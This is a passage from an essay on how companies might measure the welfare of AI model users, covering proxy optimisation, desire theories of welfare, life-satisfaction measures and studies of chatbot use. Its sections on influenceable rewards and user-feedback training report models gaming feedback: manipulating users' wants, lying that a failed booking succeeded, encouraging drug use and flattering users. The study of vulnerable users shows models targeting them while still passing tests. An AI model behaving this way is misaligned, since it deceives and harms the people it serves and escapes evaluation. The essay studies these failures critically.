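- Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level must be compact.) With some further technical assumptions, it is enough that each feature matters less and less, relative to its cost, as there is more of it.
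- The system must carry the optimization all the way through.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system is scored only on revenue and quality, and none of the four can fall below zero, it ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. Total value may well rise at first, then fall as the system takes more and more from whatever the score leaves out.

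No company trains an assistant to this theoretical limit. Deployers stop, test, and sometimes withdraw a model, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such interruptions can help. Welfare can keep rising if the person keeps revising the score to reflect what they currently care about most, and if the system changes the world slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. It also helps if the system can avoid changing features the score omits.

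These remedies assume that whoever revises the score wants the person's whole welfare to go up. Suppose the score omits the time a user spends with friends, and the company gains when that time goes to the assistant. The company can revise the score every month and never add time with friends. The theorem is about honest mistakes, but a dishonest company could get the same result just by leaving out one feature on purpose, since training the assistant to raise the score can then reduce that feature.

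### Raising the score by changing the person

Both models treat what people want as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the assistant has learnt that soothing her worries about health will satisfy her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it does that, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

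Their formal version lets the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the assistant's actions can change. One natural objective adds up the rewards as the person judges them at each moment. For example, Bob initially hates conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score the next one at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

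Judging everything by the person's original wants removes the reward for converting Bob, but if he was a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system will work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence people wouldn't want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. They also point out that the same numbers fit another story in which the influence seems good. An outsider with the complete formula and all the data might therefore still be unable to tell whether an assistant had educated its users or corrupted them. The problem resembles that of adaptive preferences, in which people come to want only what they can get, except that here a company can profit from the adaptation.

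In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model can game its feedback. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. When these users said they were tempted by drugs or violence and rewarded encouragement, the model learnt to encourage them. When a ticket-booking tool failed, it learnt to claim the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

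More worryingly, the model learnt to target vulnerable users. In the therapy conversations, the researchers described only 2% of users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model identified them from their background information and behaved badly with them, while treating everyone else properly. An average would barely reflect this harm. If 98 users in 100 each gain 0.1 points and the other two each lose 3, the average still rises. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but made little difference to the behaviour, and using another model to filter the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

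The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic, so the experiment showed what could happen but not how often. Within six months, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to GPT-4o, which led to the flattery already described. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a later trial with real people, in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned participants to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with in-person contact and more likely to return to the chatbot. Ruan and colleagues also note that although the trial had a group without AI, it mainly compares flattering chatbots with neutral ones, so it is better evidence about flattery than about whether people should use a chatbot at all.

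People can also change to fit a measure without anyone manipulating them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this "value capture". A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical, version of them, and comes to be guided by that version. For example, someone who takes up exercise for their health begins to care about their step count. Nguyen objects that institutions design such numbers to suit their own needs, above all to compare many people easily, so the numbers can't be adjusted to fit one person's life.

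A step count may still get someone to walk more. But if an assistant showed the late-night user a "calm score" after every conversation, the user might start avoiding any subject that lowered it, including whether to end the relationship. If the company then asked whether the score reflected what mattered to the user, the user would sincerely say yes. Users' agreement is normally good evidence that a measure is fair, but value capture weakens that evidence.

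### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has already tried replacing an engagement measure with one it connected to well-being. In January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing the goal he gave product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for us, while passively reading and watching may not be. He also predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, which suggests that the company was not interested only in time on the site.

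Facebook turned the goal into a points system, which Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, using internal documents. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. An angry argument under a post could therefore score highly as meaningful interaction. Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts, and political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages.

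The documents also revealed a less publicized motive, which was to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares. In 2020 Facebook reduced the role of predicted reshares for posts about health and civic matters. But according to an internal note, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change more widely if it would materially reduce the interaction measure. Facebook had introduced that measure for the sake of well-being, and it was now a reason not to make a change that staff thought would do people good.

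Facebook replied that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is fair, but the accusation that matters here is narrower. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team working to limit this. He was in effect describing an honest proxy failure. That is a reasonable account of how the problem began, but it fits less well with the company's decision to protect the measure after the warnings. Outsiders learnt of that decision only because someone leaked the documents.

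### Five tests

The following five tests are based on how measures have gone wrong in these cases, though none of the authors above proposes them. They assess how easily a setter can bend a measure, not whether it captures welfare. The outdoor temperature, for example, would pass the first three but indicates almost nothing about how anyone's life is going.

1. **Can outsiders compute the measure?** They need the formula, the weights and enough data to redo the sum, as anyone can with the Flourishing AI Benchmark. A score that depends on private conversations is harder to check, though a company could give independent researchers access under conditions that protect users.
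2. **How much is left to the setter's discretion?** This covers all seven choices, including the right to change them later. A measure does better if someone else fixed the choices, or if the company committed to them before it saw the results.
3. **Can the assistant raise it by changing wants or reports instead of lives?** Alice's assistant made her satisfied by changing what she cared about. An assistant could also leave her life and wants alone and simply coax her into giving a higher rating.
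4. **Can it show that less use would be better?** Some users would be better off with fewer conversations, or none. A count of return visits can never register this as a success, and neither can a survey that leaves out everyone who quit.
5. **Can the person measured contest it?** The late-night user should be able to find out that the company has counted a conversation as a benefit, say that it wasn't one, and have the objection make a difference to the score. An extra thumbs-down button isn't enough if the company decides what a thumbs-down means.

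## Is a person's welfare the same as getting what they want?

A company that accepts the desire account of welfare, which equates a person's welfare with getting what they want, could score its assistant by how well the assistant satisfies users' preferences. This would let users, rather than the company, decide what is good for them.

The case for measuring users' welfare by their preferences is fairly strong. People usually know their own lives better than anyone else. The late-night user knows how the last relationship ended and how badly they are sleeping, while the assistant knows only what the user has typed. Choices are also easy to observe. And a company that goes by preferences doesn't have to decide whether a life of prayer is better than a life of football. Thoma (2020), discussing the economist Robert Sugden's work, counts this humility about other people's interests as part of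 what makes orthodox welfare economics liberal.

Most AI training already relies on preferences in some form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "preferentist" approach and describes its usual model of choice, in which the probability that a person picks option *c* is proportional to e^(βU(c)). Here U(c) is how much the person values the option, and β is how reliably they choose what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose what they value most. With two options and β = 1, this becomes the formula engineers use to fit a reward model to raters' choices.

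The model assumes that people make only random mistakes, most often when the options are close in value. If people regularly pick flattering answers that they would be better off without, anyone using the model will conclude that they value flattery. More data of the same kind won't fix this. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour fits both someone who pursues certain preferences and someone who has the opposite preferences but always acts against them. The second explanation is implausible, but the behaviour alone can't rule it out. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour therefore has to assume something about how people go wrong.

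### Choices, stated wants and informed wants

The word "preference" can refer to what a person chooses, what they say they want, or what they would want if they were informed and had thought about it. The late-night user chooses to send the fifth message. Over breakfast, the same user may say they want to stop sending them. If they knew what the other person felt, they might want something else, such as ending the relationship. A deployer can promise to satisfy its users' preferences and mean any of these. It can observe choices just by running the product, but it has to ask users what they want, and somebody has to work out what they would want if informed.

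The usual reason for looking beyond people's choices is that they can rest on false beliefs. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because they think it holds water. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue that welfare can't be the satisfaction of preferences, because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. One could reply that the drinker really wants water and doesn't get it. This reply handles the bleach case better than the case of someone who wants to be a barrister because of a television series, becomes one, and hates it.

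Some wants have too little to do with a person's own life for their fulfilment to affect that person's welfare. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, after he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. Parfit has got what he wanted, but it is hard to believe his own life has gone better. A desire theorist can respond by counting only wants about one's own life. The boundary isn't sharp, though, since a mother who wants her children to thrive also wants to have been a good mother, which is about her own life.

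Self-sacrifice raises a related problem. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch describes a mildly hungry person who gives their sandwich to a famished stranger, knowing they will stay hungry. If welfare were the satisfaction of all a person's wants, giving away the sandwich would make the giver better off simply because they most wanted to do it, and nobody could ever knowingly sacrifice their own good. The case also shows that an assistant shouldn't always put the user's welfare first. If a woman asks for help giving up her job to care for her father, a good assistant will help her even if she will be worse off.

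Parfit deals with addiction, the problem he raised with his example of a daily drug, by asking what people prefer about their lives as a whole. Most people would rather not have an addict's life, even if every dose were guaranteed. But this approach ranks people's considered judgements above their choices, and a company that counts messages records only the choices.

### Wants that shrink to fit

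Even a considered judgement can be a product of bad circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He called preferences formed in this way adaptive preferences. He thought people form them without noticing, and he distinguished this from deliberately trying to be content with what one has.

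When people adapt by wanting less, a measure of preference satisfaction can rise even though nothing in their lives has improved. Suppose someone has four of the ten things they want, or 40%. If they lose hope of getting five of the others and stop wanting them, the figure rises to 80%. The economist Amartya Sen objected to judging the lives of very deprived people by their desires, because people who have been poor for a long time often don't let themselves want much. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about their situation, because they knew no other way to live.

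In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader warns outsiders against ignoring what people living in bad conditions say they want. A woman who eats last may want more food and still judge that keeping her family's support matters more, so her choice can be a sensible trade-off in an unjust household. Khader calls a want an adaptive preference only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. Even then, she thinks outsiders should talk with the person rather than overrule them.

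Her last condition suggests a practical check: improve someone's options and see whether they still want the same thing. Suppose a lonely user says they prefer the assistant to people. If they still say so after a few months in a walking group they like, the preference looks like their own. A deployer rarely has any reason to run this check. Outsiders can also be too quick to conclude that someone has merely adapted to poor options. Disabled people have often complained that others discount their satisfaction with their lives in this way.

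### The advice of a better-informed self

Many philosophers have tried to repair the desire account by defining what is good for someone as what they would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well. This simple version fails on trivial cases. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, someone going to the cinema should look up the times, but a fully informed version of them wouldn't want to, because they would already know the times.

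Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by making the informed self an adviser. A person's good is what their informed self "would want himself to want" in their actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The late-night user's adviser would know whether the other person was interested, and might still want the user to ask that person directly instead of learning it from a machine.

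David Sobel raised four objections to such theories in 1994:

- People's outlooks change, so each person has many possible advisers, at different times, who may disagree. Picking one is arbitrary, and combining them requires some rule for trading their views off.
- Some lives may be impossible to judge without living them, and living one can spoil a person's judgement of another. The adviser would have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and finally remember them all. Remembering a life from a very different outlook may not be much like living it.
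- The process might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to near-perfection might think the ordinary person's life so limited that they would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati raises two more objections in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, which Norlin (1995) reviews. First, a person's good should connect with what they care about, and they may not care what their adviser wants. For example, someone without empathy can't be moved by the wishes of an adviser who needed empathy to understand the options. Second, Rosati doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent, because anyone able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that she shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, and that her arguments don't apply to accounts that require only as much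 information as the actual person could take in.

That more modest version seems better for an assistant, which only has to make a decent guess at a person's good, not define it. Crazy88 and the co-author think some of Sobel's objections lose their force for this reason. They suggest simulating several versions of a person, developed from different starting points, and letting them vote and trade like a parliament. This answers the problem of many advisers, but somebody has to choose which versions to include, and if most of the possible versions are mad, most of a random selection would be too.

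When an assistant works out what a user would want if fully informed, the advice comes from a prediction made by a company's product. Engineers decide which facts to add, what counts as an error, and how long the imagined reflection lasts. Each choice could change the advice. For example, the late-night user's informed self might know the statistics on anxious attachment, or only what the other person feels. A friend who says "you'll thank me later" can turn out to be wrong, but nobody can show that the assistant's prediction was mistaken, because nobody ever meets the fully informed self.

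### Correcting choices from outside

Behavioural economists face the same problem in practice. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at a median of $3.12 when they chose between the mug and money, and $7.12 when they already had the mug and could sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is mistaken.

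Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein give the example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, and Thaler and Sunstein recommend the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues use the term "preference purification" for the attempt to work out what people would have chosen under those conditions.

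Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel take a more cautious approach, separating the objects of choice, such as cake and fruit, from conditions that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of the counter. If a person chooses cake over fruit under all conditions, they rank cake higher. If the choice varies, they discard the choices made when something impaired the person's attention or ability to process information, then rank only the pairs on which the remaining choices agree.

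For the late-night user, the result of this method depends heavily on which choices the analyst deletes. The user chooses reassurance at midnight and chooses to do without it at breakfast. If the analyst deletes the midnight choices because the user was exhausted, the result is that the user prefers to do without reassurance. If the analyst deletes the breakfast choices because the user was too busy to attend to the worry, the result is that the user prefers reassurance. If the analyst deletes neither, the method can't rank the two options. A company that wanted to keep subscribers could use the same method to disregard cancellations as impulsive.

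Infante and colleagues object that there may be no true preference to recover. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner could still find the cake more tempting when it is at the front, and he could not work out from facts or logic that he ought to want fruit. Purifying Joe's preferences assumes that inside him is a rational agent with a consistent ranking, whose choices are distorted by psychological faults. Psychology gives no reason to believe that this agent exists. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity.

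Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Econ within*, their reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a later defence that bases the correction of preferences on structural rationality, so it needs no inner agent. Structural rationality is about whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how they reason. This defence helps with the late-night user, who wants both to ask and to stop asking, and who can see the conflict without any theory of hidden preferences. Infante and colleagues still seem right that consistency alone doesn't settle which want should give way.

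### Preferences as evidence

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), Hausman argues that satisfying a person's preferences doesn't constitute well-being, even if those preferences are informed and rational. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, a chapter of the same book, he argues that preferences can still be evidence of well-being, whichever theory of welfare is true.

Hersch says that for the evidence to be good, people must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and be choosing for their own benefit. The smoker who knows smoking harms them and can't stop fails the third condition, as does the person who gives away the sandwich. A programmer who picks the assistant whose code runs meets all three fairly well. The late-night user doesn't know what the other person feels and may be a poor judge of how another reassurance will affect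 them, so the fifth request is weak evidence that a fifth reassurance would be good for the user.

Hausman uses platitudes, such as "enjoyment is good for people" and "illness is bad", to tell when the conditions hold without relying on a theory of welfare. Hersch replies that platitudes can equally support other evidence, including life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy. When that evidence conflicts with people's choices, Hausman's account doesn't determine which to follow. This is a gap, though perhaps less damaging than Hersch suggests, because when two kinds of evidence conflict, we have a reason to find out why.

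### Paid to leave Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, found such a disagreement. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. The researchers then randomly chose some of the users who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

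Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Their reported well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, even though people had asked for a substantial sum to leave.

They weren't necessarily wrong to ask for the money. The gain was small, and someone may reasonably accept feeling a little worse to follow the news or hear about a cousin's baby. The experiment also left out the people who wanted the most money, who may have had good reasons. The stronger evidence of a mistake is that those who had been away kept using Facebook less afterwards and put a lower price on giving it up again. This is roughly what one would expect if habit or a bad forecast had inflated their first price. Allcott and colleagues conclude that standard methods may overstate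 how much Facebook benefits its users.

Economists have begun to value AI tools by asking the same kind of question. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported that American users of generative AI would want an average of $98 to go without it for a month, which they scaled up to about $97 billion a year. Some of that surely reflects real help, since a programmer who loses a day's work each week without the tool should want a lot of money to give it up. The late-night user might also name a high price, but because they dread the first evening without it. An average can't separate these two reasons, and finding out how people feel without AI takes a deactivation experiment like those in the next section.

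The price people put on an assistant also depends on how much money they have. A student and a surgeon may rely on an assistant equally, but the student would give it up for $30 and the surgeon wouldn't for $300. In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) discusses this bias towards the wealthy in cost-benefit analysis. He also warns that economists sometimes choose a definition of social welfare because it justifies a policy they already favour, so this temptation isn't limited to companies.

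### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, which don't always reduce to a single scale. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a secure life without political freedom. That person may prefer neither option, yet a small improvement to one wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if they were indifferent. A single score can't represent this, because it must either rank one option above the other or make them equal.

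Their alternative is to align an assistant with standards that suit its role. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It puts the person's deeper values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people and may refuse to help harm them.

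They point out that much training already works this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is truthful or follows instructions, so they are assessing how good it is as an answer of its kind, not what they want in life. On this reading, the data that companies call preferences are evidence about a standard for good answers.

The proposal handles the late-night user better than any count of satisfied wants. An assistant that respects the user's values can notice that the user wants to trust their own judgement, and one that knows its limits won't claim to know what the other person feels. But a standard for good conduct doesn't measure welfare, since an assistant might meet it in every conversation while its users' lives got worse. Companies are also still inventing the role of AI assistant, and mostly define it themselves. A hospital can't easily redefine what makes a good doctor, because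 the medical profession existed before the hospital and is accountable to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the matter to negotiate the standards for AI assistants, which would keep companies from setting them alone if it happened.

### When may an assistant overrule a request?

If preferences are only imperfect evidence of welfare, an assistant will sometimes have reason to think that a request is bad for the user. That alone doesn't justify refusing. John Stuart Mill's example in *On Liberty* is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky and he knows it, the passer-by may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too distracted to think.

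Mill's example separates three situations that people easily confuse. Someone who lacks information should normally get it, and an assistant nearly always has time to provide it. Someone who lacks competence, for example during a psychotic episode, may need protection from a request they would otherwise never make. When someone knows the facts and can weigh them but disagrees about what matters, overruling their decision for their own good is the hardest kind of paternalism to defend.

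The second situation is open to abuse, because anyone can call a choice they dislike incompetent. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, guards against this. It defines capacity as the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision, and it forbids treating people as incapable merely because their decision is unwise. An assistant needs a similar rule that evidence of incompetence must come from something other than the request itself, such as the user's confusion about where they are or delusional beliefs.

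How the assistant intervenes also matters. Infante and colleagues discuss a paper in which Hausman and Brynn Welch contrast rational persuasion with "shaping", which uses flaws in people's decision-making to steer them. Telling the late-night user that this is the fifth time they have asked is persuasion. Making the replies gradually duller so that the user loses interest would be shaping, even if the user slept better as a result.

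A user who is anxious at midnight is still competent, so the assistant shouldn't refuse to discuss the message. It also shouldn't say that the other person is just busy, because it doesn't know that. Declining to make that claim isn't paternalistic, because the reason is honesty rather than the user's own good. The assistant can say what the message does and doesn't show, mention the pattern, and leave the next step to the user. It could go further if the user had asked it to beforehand, as Alice did about junk food, or had switched on a mode meant for this.

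### The five tests

How easily a company could bend a preference measure depends on which kind of preference it uses.

Outsiders can recompute a measure based on users' choices if the company releases the counts, and one based on stated wants if it also publishes its questions. They can't recompute a measure based on informed wants, because those exist only as the output of someone's model. The company has the least discretion when it measures choices, though it still decides whether midnight requests and cancellations count. It has more when it measures stated wants, and the most when it measures informed wants, because it then decides almost everything, including what an informed user would conclude.

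All three measures work badly when an assistant can change what people want. An assistant that taught the late-night user to want only reassurance would fully match their choices and stated wants. Using informed wants might help if they were worked out from what the user wanted before using the assistant, but this could also lock the user into those earlier wants, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

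Users' stated wants are the best measure for showing when they would be better off using the assistant less. If a user says they want to stop asking it questions, a week without questions counts as a success. A measure based on users' choices could show this only if the company counted staying away as a choice.

Users can contest a record of what they said they wanted by saying something else, but they will find it much harder to contest a claim about what they would want if they were better informed, because the company can treat the objection as a sign that they aren't yet informed. If the late-night user insists that they wanted only comfort, the company can reply that with more information they would have wanted something else, and the user can't prove that wrong.

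## Can an assistant go by what people say about how their lives are going?

A company could ask users how their lives are going instead of working out what they would want if they were better informed. Like a preference measure, this relies on users' own views, but it also lets them report that getting what they wanted did them no good. The late-night user who asked for reassurance and got it can say a month later that they are miserable.

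### What researchers ask

Researchers measure momentary mood by prompting people at random times of day with questions like "How happy do you feel right now?" The average of many such answers is roughly what a hedonist wants to know. For life satisfaction, people judge their lives as a whole. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". Mood and satisfaction can differ. The parents of a newborn may be tired and short-tempered most of the day and still rate their satisfaction at 9.

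The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35. Because the total combines five ratings, one careless answer affects it less than it would affect a single-question measure.

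Flourishing scales measure several parts of life separately. The PERMA Profiler, for example, covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. For accomplishment, people report things like how often they achieve the important goals they have set themselves. These headings resemble an objective list, but the person supplies every answer, so someone whose friends secretly dislike them can still score well on relationships. Anyone who wants a single total has to choose how to weight the parts, as with a composite benchmark.

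Studies of AI users often use something narrower, a loneliness scale. A typical question is how often people feel that they lack companionship.

### The WELLBY

Economists measure changes in life satisfaction in WELLBYs, short for well-being-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is a one-point change on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. In guidance from 2021, the UK Treasury valued it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, so that officials could weigh a policy's cost against benefits that have no market price. If a befriending scheme raised the satisfaction of 200 lonely people by half a point for a year, it would produce 100 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 million. On this measure, the scheme would be worth funding at £400,000 but not at £2 million.

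The unit works less well for a product with an enormous number of users. If an assistant raised the satisfaction of 100 million people by 0.01 points for a year, it would produce a million WELLBYs, worth £13 billion. But a gain of 0.01 points is very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two randomly assigned groups, a researcher needs about 16(σ/*d*)² people in each, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. If σ is 2 points, detecting a 0.01-point gain takes about 640,000 people per group. Hardly anyone except a large AI company could run such an experiment, so outsiders would find it difficult to refute a claim of £13 billion in benefits, or to show that the true figure was a loss of the same size.

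### What happens to people who use AI

Researchers have so far looked for much larger effects in much smaller groups. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the person's choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

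For a given amount of daily use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage faded among heavier users. The voice may not have caused this difference, because comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment to voice or text. People with the engaging voice talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and someone who typed for ten minutes a day may be unlike someone who talked for ten. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic, but also less dependent.

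The study's best-known result, that heavier users fared worse on all four outcomes, isn't causal, since people chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Across all nine conditions, participants became a little less lonely over the month and also saw a little less of other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. If chatbots did cause them, whether they helped people would depend on whether one measured feelings or friendships.

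*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a second randomized trial, in which Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, about three quarters later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, they were doing no better than people who had chatted with it about their hobbies. Both groups used AI, so the trial tests the effect of the advice, not of using AI in general. It is also a demanding test, because few people's lives improve measurably within three weeks of a 20-minute talk with anyone. Still, a company that measured welfare by whether users took the advice would have counted the conversations as a great success. People don't follow all advice from AI, though. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language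 models, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

Testing how AI use affects people who already rely on it requires having them stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The researchers assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 sites and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices.

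The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. A randomly chosen person who had spent two weeks without AI would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and didn't spend significantly more or less time working. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader well-being.

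There are reasons to be cautious even about the loneliness result. Participants knew which group they were in, and anyone who had read about the harms of technology could guess the expected effect of two weeks without AI. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which rules out the people who depend on it most. In the two-week group, 14% dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, and people who leave a study may differ from those who stay. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results. They designed the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on broader well-being.

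The fourth study, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), observed people's ordinary use instead of assigning them to groups. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September about their life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships, and matched their answers to their usage. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the amount people used Claude.ai had almost no relationship to any of these, even among the heaviest users. People who used AI deliberately scored higher on all four. The correlation was 0.36 for self-knowledge but only 0.17 for life satisfaction, so deliberate use statistically accounts for about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction.

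According to Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026), 86% of participants called their use of AI a deliberate choice and 69% said they could easily go a day without it, though 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit. But participants reported both their deliberateness and their well-being themselves. Someone who feels in control of their life will probably say they are in control of their AI use too, however the AI affects them.

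Life satisfaction barely changed over the six months, but people's sense of their own capabilities fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic says that increased use of Claude didn't explain the fall, and that the timing may have contributed, because many young people start a course or a job in September. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had taken the long break felt more competent two weeks after it ended, though not at the end of the break itself. Neither study tested whether AI makes people feel less able, and only 28% of Anthropic's original group answered the second survey.

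### If amount hardly matters, why did stopping help?

Anthropic's finding that the amount of use hardly matters is compatible with the finding that people felt less lonely without AI. Anthropic compared people who use Claude more with people who use it less, and included nobody who used no AI. Suppose that using an assistant at all makes someone a little lonelier, because they stop asking colleagues for help, but that a further hour a day makes no difference. A comparison of light and heavy users would then find no difference in loneliness, although both groups would be less lonely without the assistant.

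In the deactivation experiment, people who had used AI for longer each day gained no more from the break than people who had used it less, which fits this explanation. Another result fits it badly. People with older ChatGPT accounts gained more from the break, whereas Anthropic found almost no link between well-being and how long people had used Claude.

Other differences between users could also hide an effect. If people with interesting jobs use Claude more and are already more satisfied, their satisfaction could mask some of the harm from using it. Claude users may also spend hours with other assistants, which Anthropic can't see. Such comparisons can also make AI use look more harmful than it is. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression, but that could easily be because depressed people turn to AI.

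The two studies' findings differ less than their headlines suggest. Anthropic found no link between the amount of AI use and life satisfaction, and in the experiment, taking a break from AI had no clear effect on broader well-being. The conflict is over people's social lives. The experiment deserves more weight there because it randomly assigned who stopped using AI, but it is a single experiment with a small effect, and it can't show what a year without AI would do.

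### Who chose the questions

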